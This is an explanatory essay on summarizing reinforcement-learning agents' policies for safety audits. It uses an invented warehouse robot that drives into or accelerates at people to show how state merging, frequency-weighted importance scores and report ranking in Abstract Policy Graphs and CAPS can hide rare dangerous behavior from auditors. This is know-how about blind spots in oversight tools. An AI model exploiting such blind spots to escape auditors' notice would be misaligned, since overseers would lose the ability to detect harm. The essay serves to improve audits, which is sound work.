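# How coarse a summary of an agent's policy should be, and what auditors miss

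## What a policy summary is and how it can lose a rare behavior

A policy summary is a short account of how a trained agent behaves across the situations it may meet. The agent usually learns through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts its behavior to raise the score. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. A policy for driving a car or running a warehouse covers far more situations than anyone could read through. Auditors, the people or programs that judge whether an agent is safe, therefore work from a summary, such as a diagram with a few dozen nodes, a decision tree, some recorded clips or a page of prose.

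Each of these summaries leaves things out, and each has a setting that makes it coarser (fewer distinctions) or finer. The concern is that coarse summaries will omit behavior that is both rare and dangerous. Auditors need bigger summaries if coarse ones routinely do this, but if it happens only when summaries are built in a particular way, auditors need ones built differently.

### States, actions and Q-values

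Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function, a discount factor and the probability of starting in each state. A state is one full description of the agent and its environment. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and the reward function gives the score for that step. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

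An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A Q-value attaches to a state and an action together. It is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

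The sum runs over all possible next states s′, with T for the transition probability and R for the reward.

Abel illustrates these ideas with a textbook grid of eleven open cells, using γ = 0.99. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. Entering the top right cell gives a reward of +1, entering the cell just below it gives −1, and either ends the episode. When the agent is immediately to the left of the −1 cell, moving right has a Q-value of −1. Moving up has a Q-value of 0.99, because it leaves the agent one step from the +1 cell and the Q-value assumes it acts well afterwards. In the starting corner, the best and worst actions differ by only about 0.01, since the worst the agent can do is bump into a wall and lose a step.

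An agent that knew the true Q-values of the best policy could pick the action with the largest Q-value in each state, but real agents only have learned estimates. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning, the best-known algorithm for learning these values, assumes among other things that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. No real agent does that, and its estimates are likely to be worst in the states it has rarely visited.

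### What an auditor wants from a summary

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, argue that summarizing an agent's strategy should be a research problem of its own. They note that specifying what a system does in every state is typically infeasible, and that even an experienced driver has never considered many of the states an autonomous car can be in, such as when a child runs out after a bouncing ball. They propose showing users, before deployment, how the agent behaves in carefully selected states, so that people can choose between agents, work alongside one, decide how much autonomy to grant it or approve its strategy. In their view, a good summary covers the states likely to interest the user, is short enough to review, fits the user's purpose and gives some context, such as how likely each state is.

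*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) defines the goal precisely enough to compute. A summary consists of k pairs, each a state and the action the agent takes there, and a reader guesses the rest of the policy from them. The best summary of size k is the one that brings the reader's reconstruction closest to the real policy. The paper measures closeness in two ways: the share of unseen states on which the reconstruction predicts the right action, and the difference in value between the real and reconstructed policies.

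How well a reader can reconstruct the policy from example actions depends on how they guess the agent's other actions. One simulated reader inferred a goal from the examples and predicted actions that would serve it (inverse reinforcement learning). The other predicted the action it had seen in the most similar states (imitation learning). Across a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment, reconstructions were generally best when the examples had been chosen for the kind of reader that used them. In a later study of 147 people, participants seemed to guess in different ways in different settings.

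Both scores are averages, but an auditor, unlike the average user, is looking for particular faults. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish a reward fault, where an episode earns less than some threshold, from a functional fault, where it contains a state that breaks a safety requirement. An agent can sometimes earn more reward by committing a functional fault. For example, a driverless car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner. The auditor is looking for functional faults, and one can be enough to withhold approval, however well the agent does on the other steps.

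### A warehouse robot in two versions

In an invented example, a robot carries goods along warehouse aisles. On 1 step in 10,000, a person is in its aisle and the robot should stop.

In version A, the robot accelerates only when the person is there, so the action itself is rare. In version B, it drives forward when the person is there, just as it does in an empty aisle, so the action is common but the state is rare. The missed stop sign is similar to version B.

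Suppose a summary treats the aisle with a person in it like any other stretch of aisle, predicts "drives forward" there, and is right about everything else. Its fidelity, the share of steps on which it correctly predicts the agent's action, is 99.99% for version A and 100% for version B. No measure of predictive accuracy can reveal a problem in version B, because the summary makes no wrong predictions about it.

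The two kinds of reader in Lage and colleagues' work would make different predictions here. A reader who has concluded that the robot aims to deliver goods without hurting anyone will expect it to stop, which is wrong for both versions. A reader who extrapolates from similar states will expect it to drive on, which is wrong for version A and correct for version B. The correct prediction helps that reader little unless the summary also makes clear that a person is standing there.

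### Merging states, merging steps, and choosing what to show

There are broadly three ways to make a summary coarser, and the first is to merge states. In Abel's example, a hiker heading back to a tent can ignore the clouds, the breeze and the exact number of paces to the river, and think of the whole forest as six places. State aggregation does this formally with a function that assigns every fully described situation, or ground state, to one of a smaller number of groups, or abstract states. The number of groups, or the tolerance for treating two states as alike, sets the coarseness.

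A summary can also compress time by listing skills, such as "go to the bridge" or "fetch a pallet", instead of individual steps. Researchers often formalize these skills as options, which last several steps and have rules for starting and stopping. Such a summary leaves out whatever the robot does between the start and the end of a skill.

The remaining way to summarize a policy is to leave states and steps as they are and show only some of them, or describe them in words. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines a summary that shows selected states as k clips, each a run of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them, so k and l set the coarseness. A selection rule chooses the clips. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Amir and Amir tested on human participants in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), favors states where the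 agent's best and worst Q-values are far apart. In the eleven-cell grid, it would prefer the cell beside the −1, where the gap is 1.99, to the starting corner. *From Actions to Words* (2025) explores summaries in prose and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

Work on these methods is spread unevenly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the methods that explain a whole policy, 34 build a simpler stand-in for it, most often a decision tree (17) or a graph (9). Another 29 are policy summaries proper, including 13 that show sequences of behavior and 8 that show critical states. Eight more methods cluster states into groups that a person can describe.

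### What makes two states "the same"

Anyone who merges states needs a rule for which ones may go together. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives the standard list of five rules for Markov decision processes (MDPs). Three of them recur throughout the literature on summaries.

Under the strictest of the five rules, two states may merge if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability. The second rule requires every action to have the same Q-value in both states under every policy, and the third requires this only under the best possible policy. The fourth requires both states to have the same best action, with the same value. The fifth and loosest requires only the same best action.

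The rules can be ordered from strictest to loosest. A looser rule permits every merger that a stricter one does, so it allows coarser summaries. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman show how much the resulting number of states can differ. In a small grid world with a color and a counter that each take d values, the number of states grows with d². Merging states with equal Q-values reduces this to growth with d. Merging states that share a best action, whether or not they must also share its value, leaves a number of states that does not depend on d.

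Li and colleagues proved that planning afresh using only the merged states will still find a best policy under the first four rules, but may fail to under the loosest, the best-action rule. Imagine a junction where turning left leads to a state worth 10, while turning right gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 1. If the agent should drive straight on in both of those later states, the best-action rule merges them. The merged description keeps the best action but loses the difference in value, so the two turns seem to lead to the same place and turning right looks better because of its immediate reward.

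These definitions refer to the best possible policy, which an auditor does not have, so the practical substitute is the agent's own policy. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) restates the loosest rule as preserving the action that a given policy selects, and Zolfagharian and colleagues merge states using the Q-values that the trained agent has learned. They reason that two states with equal learned Q-values are the same state to the agent. This is a sensible way to describe the agent, but it carries over the agent's mistakes. If the robot has never learned that driving on is harmful when a person is in the aisle, its Q-values there may match those for an empty aisle.

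Applied exactly, the rules treat the two versions of the robot as follows.

| States merge when they share | Version A (accelerates) | Version B (drives forward) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's chosen action | Person state stays separate | Person state joins ordinary driving |
| The agent's learned Q-values | Person state stays separate | Joins ordinary driving if the agent never learned the cost |
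| Rewards and transitions | Separate if the model of the warehouse registers collisions | Separate if the model of the warehouse registers collisions |

Exact rules are rarely much use, though. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that such rules cannot merge any states in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, so the paper studies rules that accept near matches. One such rule merges states whose Q-values differ by no more than some tolerance ε. Under this rule, two states can match a third without matching each other. With a tolerance of 0.1, states worth 0.90 and 1.06 both match one worth 0.98, but they do not match each other. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting Q-values into buckets of width d and merging states whose Q-values fall into the same bucket for every action.

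Tolerance can also hide version A. Suppose the Q-values for driving forward and accelerating are 9.6 and 9.4 in an empty aisle, but 9.3 and 9.5 when a person is present. The robot prefers to drive forward in the empty aisle and to accelerate when someone is there. Buckets of width 1 put all four values in the same bucket, from 9 to 10, so the two states merge (assuming the other actions agree). Buckets of width 0.1 keep the states separate. Guarantees exist for approximate merging, but they are loose when γ is close to 1. Abel bounds the value lost through a tolerance of ε at 2ε/(1 − γ)² when rewards are at most 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, although no policy in that problem can be worth more than 100.

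The rule for merging states can also take into account how often the agent visits each one. A merged state's reward is an average over the original states, and weighting them by visits is a natural choice. Suppose driving forward earns 1 in an empty aisle and −100 when it hits someone. Averaged over 10,000 steps of version B, the merged state's reward for driving forward is about 0.99, almost the same as for an empty aisle. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses visit frequencies in deciding what to merge, and gets much smaller descriptions. In its example of an endless chain of states, the whole task can collapse into a single abstract state if the policy always moves right. This is attractive for efficient learning, but in an audit it means that the rarer a dangerous state is, the less it counts against a merger.

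A small summary can still be safe. One with only two abstract states, "person in the aisle" and "no person in the aisle", would expose both versions of the robot at once, while one with thousands of abstract states could split the warehouse by shelf number and battery level and expose neither. But the two-state summary works because its author already thought of people in aisles. A method that finds its own groups needs something in its merging rule that leads it to that distinction.

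### Three places to lose the behavior

The robot's behavior can be lost at three points before it reaches the auditor. The log may never contain it, the summary may merge it with ordinary driving, or the final report may omit it even though the summary lists it separately.

In the first case, if an event happens on a fraction p of steps, and steps are independent, a log of n steps contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the warehouse robot, p is 0.0001, so a log of 500 steps has about a 4.9% chance of including the person. A log of 10,000 steps has only a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 steps, and 99% takes about 46,000. The number of steps needed for 95% is roughly three divided by p.

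An auditor can also use the formula in reverse to find which event rates a clean log rules out. After 500 steps without incident, the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence only events that happen more often than about once in 170 steps. The same limit applies to the samples researchers use to score summaries. For their HIV simulator, Lage and colleagues measured accuracy on states from 5 episodes of 200 steps. That was enough for their purpose, but a sample of that size would include a 1-in-10,000 event less than 10% of the time.

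Seeing the event once may not be enough either, because clustering methods often need several examples to form a group. The log needs about 91,500 steps to have a 95% chance of including at least five with a person present.

Assuming that steps are independent overstates the chance that a log includes an encounter, because a person who appears in an aisle stays for more than one step. If each encounter lasts ten steps, then 1 step in 10,000 means one encounter in 100,000 steps. A continuous log of 500 steps then has about a 0.5% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires around 300,000 steps. If a much longer record exists, drawing single steps from it at random would roughly restore the original figures. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that logs of unsafe states are hard to capture from real systems, which often makes a simulator unavoidable. But if the simulated warehouse has no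 people in it, p is zero. Some methods don't need a log. Formal verification, for example, can work from an over-approximation, a simplified model that includes every behavior of the real system and possibly some it does not have.

If a summary loses a behavior by merging, collecting more data won't recover it. Under the chosen-action rule, version B is merged with ordinary driving whether the log contains one encounter or a thousand. Recovering it requires a different rule or a tighter tolerance, and which one works depends on whether the danger lies in the action or in the state.

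The last place a rare behavior can be lost is easy to overlook, because the analysis has already found the behavior. Say a graph of the robot's policy has 200 abstract states, one of which is "person in the aisle: accelerates", and the report prints the twenty most visited. The dangerous state ranks near the bottom, so the auditor never sees it. Ranking by importance instead of frequency helps only as far as the measure of importance is sound. HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so in version B, where the values for stopping and driving on may be close, the state can score low and be left out. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a related weakness in which two agents that act alike in the states the algorithm picks as important can have similar summaries, even though one agent is far better than the other.

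The probability that an auditor sees the behavior is the product of three probabilities: that the log contains it, that the summary keeps it separate if the log contains it, and that the report shows it if the summary keeps it separate. Gathering 30,000 steps instead of 500 raises the first from 5% to 95%, but the product is still zero if the merging rule or the ranking makes either of the other two zero.

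## Abstract Policy Graphs: splitting states until no feature seems to matter

A method can start with a few very large groups of states and split them wherever a difference seems to matter, instead of deciding in advance which states belong together. Topin and Veloso (2019) do this in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* to build an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node is an abstract state and shows the action the agent takes there. Each arrow gives the probability that the agent moves from one abstract state to another in a single step. Five of the nine graph methods in Saulières's survey compute abstract states, and this one does so from the agent's actions and value estimates.

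### How the algorithm builds the graph

The algorithm needs the policy, the value function V and a set of recorded transitions, each with a state, the action taken and the next state. It also needs every state as a list of binary features, such as "the robot carries a load" or "a person is in the aisle". The agent doesn't have to use these features, so someone can write them afterwards. But a hazard that none of the features describes can never get a group of its own.

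The recorded transitions may date from training, when the agent behaved differently, so the algorithm first discards those where the present policy would choose another action. It groups the rest by action, so all the states where the warehouse robot drives forward form one group and all those where it turns left form another. Within each group, it scores each feature's importance by how much the value of a state varies with that feature. It then finds the group and feature with the highest score, splits that group in two on that feature, recomputes the scores and repeats. It stops when no score exceeds a threshold ε, so a larger ε gives a coarser graph.

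The resulting groups contain states with the same action and roughly the same value. This is close to the fourth of Li and colleagues' five rules, but uses the agent's own policy instead of the best one. Topin and Veloso want to group states from which the agent will go on to behave alike, but finding those groups directly takes a lot of computation. They use V because it already summarizes the agent's future, and they reason that states of similar value probably lead to similar futures in terms of reward. That is a reasonable guess, though very different futures can add up to the same total reward.

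The algorithm calculates the probability on each arrow by counting transitions. If 30 of the 100 transitions from one group lead to another, the arrow between them gets a probability of 0.3. This is an average over the group, so it may be wrong for a particular state.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions, and at worst with the square of the number of features. This makes it practical for an auditor to use a long log to catch rare events.

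### Importance depends on frequency

For a binary feature, the importance score within a group is

I = (mean V with the feature on − mean V with it off) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the group's transitions in which the feature is on. The algorithm ignores the sign when it compares I with ε. The square root is at its largest, 1/2, when the feature is on half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the feature becomes rare. A rare feature therefore needs a much bigger effect on value to cause a split.

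| Share of the group with the feature on (p) | Change in value needed for a split at ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 |
| 1/100 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 32 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A person is in the robot's aisle on 1 step in 10,000. With ε = 1, the algorithm separates those states from the rest of a group only if the person changes the value by more than about 100, but it splits on a feature that is on half the time if the feature changes the value by more than 2. Lowering ε reduces both thresholds but keeps their ratio at 50 to 1. If a person changes the value by 20, ε must be below 0.2 for the algorithm to separate those states, and at that setting it also splits on any feature that is on half the time and changes the value by more than 0.4. The algorithm could fill the graph with minor distinctions before it separated the states with a person in the aisle.

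The formula comes from *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), which proposes a way to rank the features behind any trained model's output. It defines a feature's importance as the standard deviation of the model's average output across the feature's values, with each value weighted by its frequency. This suits someone who wants to know what drives a model's output overall. A feature that is nearly always off explains little of the overall variation, even if it changes the output drastically when it is on.

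An earlier split can lead the algorithm to split on a rare feature it would otherwise miss. Suppose people appear only near the packing station, where the robot spends 1% of its steps. Suppose also that states near the station are worth about 15 more than others because a delivery is close. "Near the packing station" then scores about 1.5, and the algorithm splits on it. Among the states near the station, a person is present on 1 step in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. If a person lowers the value by 20, the feature's score rises from 0.2 to about 2, and the algorithm now splits on it too.

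However, the rescue depends on luck, because some other feature must both matter enough to cause a split and correlate with the danger. If people are equally likely to appear anywhere in the warehouse, splitting on location leaves p at about 1 in 10,000 in every group.

The p in the formula is also a frequency in the sample, which may differ from the frequency in use. An auditor who suspects that people in aisles are a problem can raise the score directly by adding more states that include them to the sample, but this doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

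### What ε limits

In Topin and Veloso's formula, a feature's score is the difference in mean value multiplied by a square root that is never more than 1/2. The difference is therefore always at least twice the score, and for the person in the aisle it is about 100 times the score. This contradicts their claim that if no feature scores above ε, switching any one feature should not be expected to change the value by more than ε.

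Zien and colleagues correctly read the score for a binary feature as the change in output when the feature moves by one standard deviation. Going from off to on is a move of two standard deviations for a feature that is on half the time, and about 100 for one that is on 1 time in 10,000. The limit on the difference in means is therefore ε/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the time the feature is on. This limit is loosest for the features an auditor of rare behavior cares about most.

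Even the corrected limit covers only a difference between two averages, and opposite effects can cancel in an average. Suppose half the warehouse's aisles run north and half run south, and the robot faces north half the time in both kinds of aisle. A state has a value of 10 when the robot faces the way the aisle runs and 0 otherwise. The mean value is 5 whichever way the aisle runs and whichever way the robot faces. Both features therefore score zero and the algorithm never splits on either, although turning the robot around always changes the value by 10. The algorithm misses this because it looks at one feature at a time, not because any state is rare.

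Topin and Veloso advise setting ε to the smallest gap in Q-value between the best and second-best action in any state. This gap is 1 in their test environment, but a large real policy will probably have some state where two actions are almost equally good. In that case ε would be near zero, and the graph may become enormous. That one state would determine how coarse the graph is, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

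The penalty on rare features comes from the choice of importance score, so even a coarse graph could avoid much of it with a different score. Zien and colleagues describe an older measure that compares the mean output when a feature is present with the mean over everything. It was designed to find important substrings in sequences such as DNA. For a feature that is present 1 time in 10,000, the score is 99.99% of the full difference between the means with and without the feature. With that score and ε = 1, the algorithm would separate the person from the empty aisle at a change in value of just over 1. It would also separate every other rare feature with an effect that large, including harmless ones, so the graph would grow.

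### The two versions of the robot

In version A, the robot accelerates only when a person is in the aisle. The algorithm first sorts transitions by action, so accelerating gets its own group before any importance score is used. One recorded transition is enough to create that group, no matter how rare the behavior is or how large ε is.

That transition has to show the present policy's action, though. Suppose the log comes from training, when the robot still stopped for people. The present policy would accelerate in those states, so the algorithm discards the old transitions as out of date, and the acceleration never appears in the graph. But to decide which transitions to discard, the algorithm already has to compute the present policy's action in each state. Listing the discarded states with those actions would reveal the behavior with almost no extra work.

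The node may also be hard to interpret. The algorithm describes each abstract state by its action and the features it split on to create that state. It made no splits to create Version A's node, so the description is just "accelerates", with no mention of a person. An auditor would have to look up the original states to find out what they have in common.

If the robot also accelerates on clear straight aisles, say on 1 step in 100, the person joins that group and needs a split after all. But p within the group is about 1/100, so a change in value of about 10 is enough to trigger it.

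In Version B, where the robot drives forward as usual, whether the states split depends entirely on the value function. In the earlier example, driving forward earned 1 in an empty aisle and −100 when the robot hit someone. If the value function reflects these rewards and the two futures are otherwise alike, the difference is 101 and the feature scores 1.01, barely enough for a split at ε = 1. If the collision had earned −90 instead, the score would have been 0.91 and the states with and without a person would have stayed merged.

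If the value function doesn't register the harm at all, the difference is zero, and so is the score. No choice of ε will then make the algorithm separate the person, and neither will a larger sample or an earlier split. (A learned function is rarely perfectly flat, so a minute ε might separate the person by accident, along with nearly everything else.)

This can happen when the reward leaves out the harm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, judges agents on a performance function that they do not observe and that may differ from their reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses one of these environments, a 6×6 grid where a box blocks the direct path to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible and carries a penalty that is missing from the visible reward. If two states differ only in whether the box is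 stuck in a corner, and the remaining routes to the goal are equally long, the visible reward does not train a value function to distinguish them.

The agent may also not have learned about the harm even though the reward includes it. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup consider significant events that occur independently of the agent's actions, much as a person might walk into an aisle. They warn that conventional algorithms are likely to converge slowly when such events occur only at their natural rate.

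However, a value function can be accurate even for rare events. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) studies a method that estimates each state's value partly from the values of the states that follow it, instead of waiting for complete outcomes. For environments with finitely many states, Cheng and Weare prove that this method can keep a fixed relative accuracy with a number of observations that grows only polynomially in the number of states, even where directly averaging outcomes has an exponentially large relative error. So a well-trained value function may reflect a rare collision if the reward accounts for it.

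Version B might slightly change the arrow probabilities even when the person has no node. If a collision ends the episode, some transitions from "drives forward" lead to the terminal node, but the algorithm sends every other ending there too. If the robot drives into the loading bay and finishes a delivery on 1 step in 200, the arrow to the terminal node has a probability of 0.0051 with collisions and 0.0050 without them, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

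Topin and Veloso allow other functions in place of V, so an auditor could use one that is 1 when the robot is about to hit someone and 0 otherwise. This function would capture the harm even if the reward omits it. The frequency penalty still applies, so ε would have to be below 0.01 for the person to cause a split.

### The PrereqWorld experiments

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing task. The agent must produce a target item, and some items require others first. It can hold at most one of each item, and making something usually uses up its ingredients. In a four-item example, item 1 needs items 3 and 4, and item 3 needs item 4. The agent makes item 4, turns it into item 3, makes another item 4 and then makes item 1. With m items, a state is a list of m binary features recording which ones the agent has. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each step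 until it makes the target item.

The graphs can be informative here. In one with eight items, the algorithm describes a node as the states where items 2 and 3 are present, and the agent's action there is to make item 1. Making item 1 requires exactly those two items, so a person can confirm that the agent has learned the recipe.

The first experiment used 15 items, which gives 2^15 = 32,768 states, and tested how accurately a graph built from some of the states identifies which features matter in any given state. With 10% of the non-terminal states, it correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time, and with 80% of them, 98.7% of the time, whether or not the environment involved chance. Because these scores are per feature and each state has 15 features, an error rate of 7% means about one wrong feature per state on average, and 1.3% means about one for every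 five states. Topin and Veloso suspect that the remaining errors come from the order in which the algorithm makes its splits.

Topin and Veloso also tested predictions of the agent's actions several steps ahead. In a deterministic environment, the predictions were consistently correct. In two environments with randomness, accuracy fell gradually as the horizon grew, which they attribute to the averaged transition probabilities.

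They also measured how the graph grows, and the result is strong for anyone who wants a readable summary. Going from 5 items to 30 raises the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824, but the number of nodes grew less than sixfold. They attribute this to the graph's size depending more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states exist.

It shows little about rare dangers, though, because the worst the agent can do in PrereqWorld is waste steps. The features are also well balanced, with each item other than the target present in exactly half of the non-terminal states. Since the first experiment used each state at most once, p is close to 1/2 for all of these features before the algorithm sorts by action, and the formula is most sensitive near 1/2.

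The value functions were also ideal. Topin and Veloso computed them by value iteration, which uses a full model of the environment, and ran it until the values stopped changing. Their experiments therefore could not include an agent that never learned the penalty for something, as in version B. The samples for the prediction and graph-size experiments were also large. They contained half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, or about 268 million transitions for the largest environment.

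The test could also miss a single odd state. In each environment, the first experiment tested 1,000 of the 16,384 non-terminal states, so any particular state had about a 6% chance of being included. Researchers could check for such misses directly by planting a rare harmful behavior in an agent and counting how often the graph has a node for it, at several frequencies of the behavior and values of ε.

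*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people could use Topin and Veloso's graphs, and compared them with the group's own method, CAPS. One task was Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to build up speed and climb a hill. The researchers showed online workers a picture of the car and one of the graphs, and asked which node matched the picture. Only 1 of 39 got it right. After learning the correct node, 28% correctly chose the car's next action, compared with 3% of workers who had no graph.

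The nodes in these graphs had no descriptions in words, which probably explains much of the difficulty. Liu and colleagues add that the graphs can quickly become too large when the policy involves chance or the environment is big. The auditor loses information here at the last of the three points, the report. Even if Version A's robot had its own node, the auditor might not connect that node with a person standing in an aisle.

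## CAPS: trading accuracy against the size of the graph

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) is the method that Liu and colleagues compared with Topin and Veloso's graphs in the Mountain Car test. It also represents the policy as a graph of abstract states, but it describes each node in English and chooses the size of the graph by applying a fixed penalty per node. It therefore selects a more detailed graph only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for the extra nodes. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *CAPS*, and Liu's group later extended it with estimates of how likely the agent is to fail.

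### How CAPS builds a graph

A user first writes some predicates, which are simple statements that are true or false of any state, such as "there is a stop sign" or "the car is moving fast". CAPS then records fewer than 500 of the agent's steps. For each step it stores the state, the action, the next state, the state's value and the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the action probabilities are in that state. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and 1 bit if it picks between two actions with equal probability.

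CAPS groups the recorded steps with an algorithm called CLTree. According to *FIND IT*, a paper on clustering, CLTree scatters artificial points evenly over the space of possible data, then repeatedly cuts the space where doing so best separates real points from artificial ones. Regions dense with real points become groups. The cuts form a decision tree, so stopping higher up the tree gives fewer, larger groups. CAPS clusters on the action and the value as well as the state, since similar states can have different actions and values.

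Each group becomes a node, and each arrow shows an action and the probability of moving to another group. Topin and Veloso's nodes have one action each, whereas a CAPS node can contain states with different actions. CAPS doesn't use the predicates for clustering, so a hazard that nobody wrote a predicate for can get its own node, although the node's label won't mention the hazard. In Topin and Veloso's method, a hazard can't get its own node if no feature describes it.

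Users can set the height of the tree themselves. Otherwise CAPS picks the height that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (V_avg(c) − V_est(c))² + (1/n) Σ H(Π(c)) + αn

where n is the number of groups at that height and both sums run over the groups c.

The first term is the value error. V_avg(c) is the average of the agent's value estimates over the states in the group. V_est(c) is a second estimate, which CAPS works out from where the arrows lead:

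V_est(c) = γ Σ P(c, c′) V_avg(c′)

P(c, c′) is the share of group c's steps that lead to group c′. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that the arrows misrepresent where the agent is heading.

The second term measures how much the agent's actions vary within each node. Π(c) gives the share of the group's states in which the agent takes each action, and H is its entropy. A node where the agent always drives forward scores zero.

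The third term is a penalty of α for each node in the graph, so raising α makes the graph coarser. Liu and colleagues found that the value error and the entropy both fall as the graph grows, but that beyond some size the improvement is smaller than the penalty for the extra nodes.

Small graphs are easier to read, and their probabilities are also more reliable. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) points out that describing states in more detail leaves fewer observations of each one from which to estimate those probabilities. If CAPS divides 500 steps among 20 groups, each group has 25 steps on average. With 25 steps, the estimate for an arrow with a true probability of 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

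### When a rare state earns its own node

The objective averages over groups without weighting them by size, so a group with one step counts as much as a group with 400. This gives rare behavior more weight once it has its own group, but it is harder for rare behavior to get one.

Suppose a graph has ten groups, and one contains 1,000 states. The agent takes the same action in 999 of them and a different action in the last. (CAPS normally records too few steps for a group this big, but an auditor could supply a longer log.) The group's entropy is about 0.011 bits. If the other nine groups have one action each, separating the odd state lowers the average entropy by about 0.001 bits. Leaving the value error aside, the split is worth an extra node only if α is below 0.001. Dividing a group split evenly between two actions would lower the average by 0.1 bits, almost 90 times as much. As with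 Topin and Veloso's importance score, capturing a rare difference requires a much lower threshold than capturing a common one.

However, the odd state's chances of getting its own group also depend on the rest of the graph. If the other nine groups have an entropy of 0.5 bits each, separating the odd state lowers the average entropy by about 0.04 bits, because it adds an eleventh group with zero entropy. Separating a harmless state with a clear action would lower it by much the same amount. A setting of α that separates the dangerous state would therefore probably separate many trivial ones too.

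CAPS also uses one height for the whole tree. If the odd state separates only at the eighth level, CAPS can't show it without making all the other cuts down to that level and adding their nodes to the graph.

The value error can penalize a graph for showing a dangerous state. A state's value includes the reward for the current step, but the formula for V_est, as both CAPS papers print it, counts only later rewards. Say the robot hits a person, receives a reward of −100, and the episode ends. If that state has its own group, V_avg is −100 and V_est is 0, so the squared error is 10,000. With eleven groups, this adds about 909 to the objective. If the state instead shares a group with 999 others worth 50 each, it only lowers the group's average value from 50 to 49.85.

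The printed formula would therefore assign a large error to any graph that isolated the collision, and a larger collision penalty would increase that error. Adding the group's average reward to V_est would reduce the error to zero in this example. The omission may only be a misprint, but anyone implementing CAPS from the papers should check it.

### Following the rare state through the graph

As in the earlier calculation, a log of 500 steps has at most a 5% chance of including the person. CAPS's log may also come from very few episodes. The example command in McCalmon and colleagues' published code runs the Mountain Car agent for three episodes, and three episodes have only a 3% chance of including something that happens in 1 episode in 100.

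If the log does contain the event, clustering may still hide it. CAPS treats the action as just one of the clustering's inputs, whereas Topin and Veloso's method sorts steps by action first. CLTree finds dense regions, which a single step can't form, so the step will probably end up in a group with its nearest neighbors.

Suppose the state with the person joins a group of 999 ordinary driving states, and failure is certain from that state but impossible from the others. The danger might show in three places in the node.

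The first is its description, which includes a predicate only if it holds in more than a set share β of the group's states. "A person is in the aisle" holds in 0.1% of them, so the description omits it at any sensible β. "The aisle is empty" holds in 99.9%, so the description would probably include it, although it is false in the one state that matters.

An earlier method by Hayes and Shah included a predicate only if it held for every state in the group. A single exception was enough to remove a predicate, and the method often found nothing that all the states had in common, so Liu and colleagues relaxed the rule. For one group in Cartpole, a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the earlier method gave no description, while CAPS reported among other things that the pole was standing up. The relaxed rule is better for ordinary readers, but the strict rule has an advantage for auditors.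 One person in the aisle would have removed "the aisle is empty" from the label, and an auditor might have asked why it was missing.

The arrows could also reveal the danger. In version A, where the robot accelerates at the person, the node has an arrow for accelerating with a probability of 0.1%. This is the clearest sign of the behavior left after the merger, if the graph displays arrows with such low probabilities. In version B, the robot drives forward in all 1,000 states, so the arrows show no such sign.

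The last place is the failure probability. CAPS borrows a method for training a neural network to predict failures, applies the network to each state in a group and displays the average. If one of the 1,000 states is certain to fail and the rest are safe, the node shows 0.1% even if the network is perfectly accurate. It would show the same figure if every state carried a 0.1% risk. Displaying the highest probability in the group next to the average would distinguish the two cases, since the auditor would see 100% in the first and 0.1% in the second.

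Another remedy is to run the network on all its training data and list the states with the highest predictions. This would take little extra work and could reveal a danger absent from the graph's log. Liu and colleagues train the network on about 100,000 samples, which would include around ten with a person if the samples were independent, but CAPS displays predictions only for the few hundred states behind the graph.

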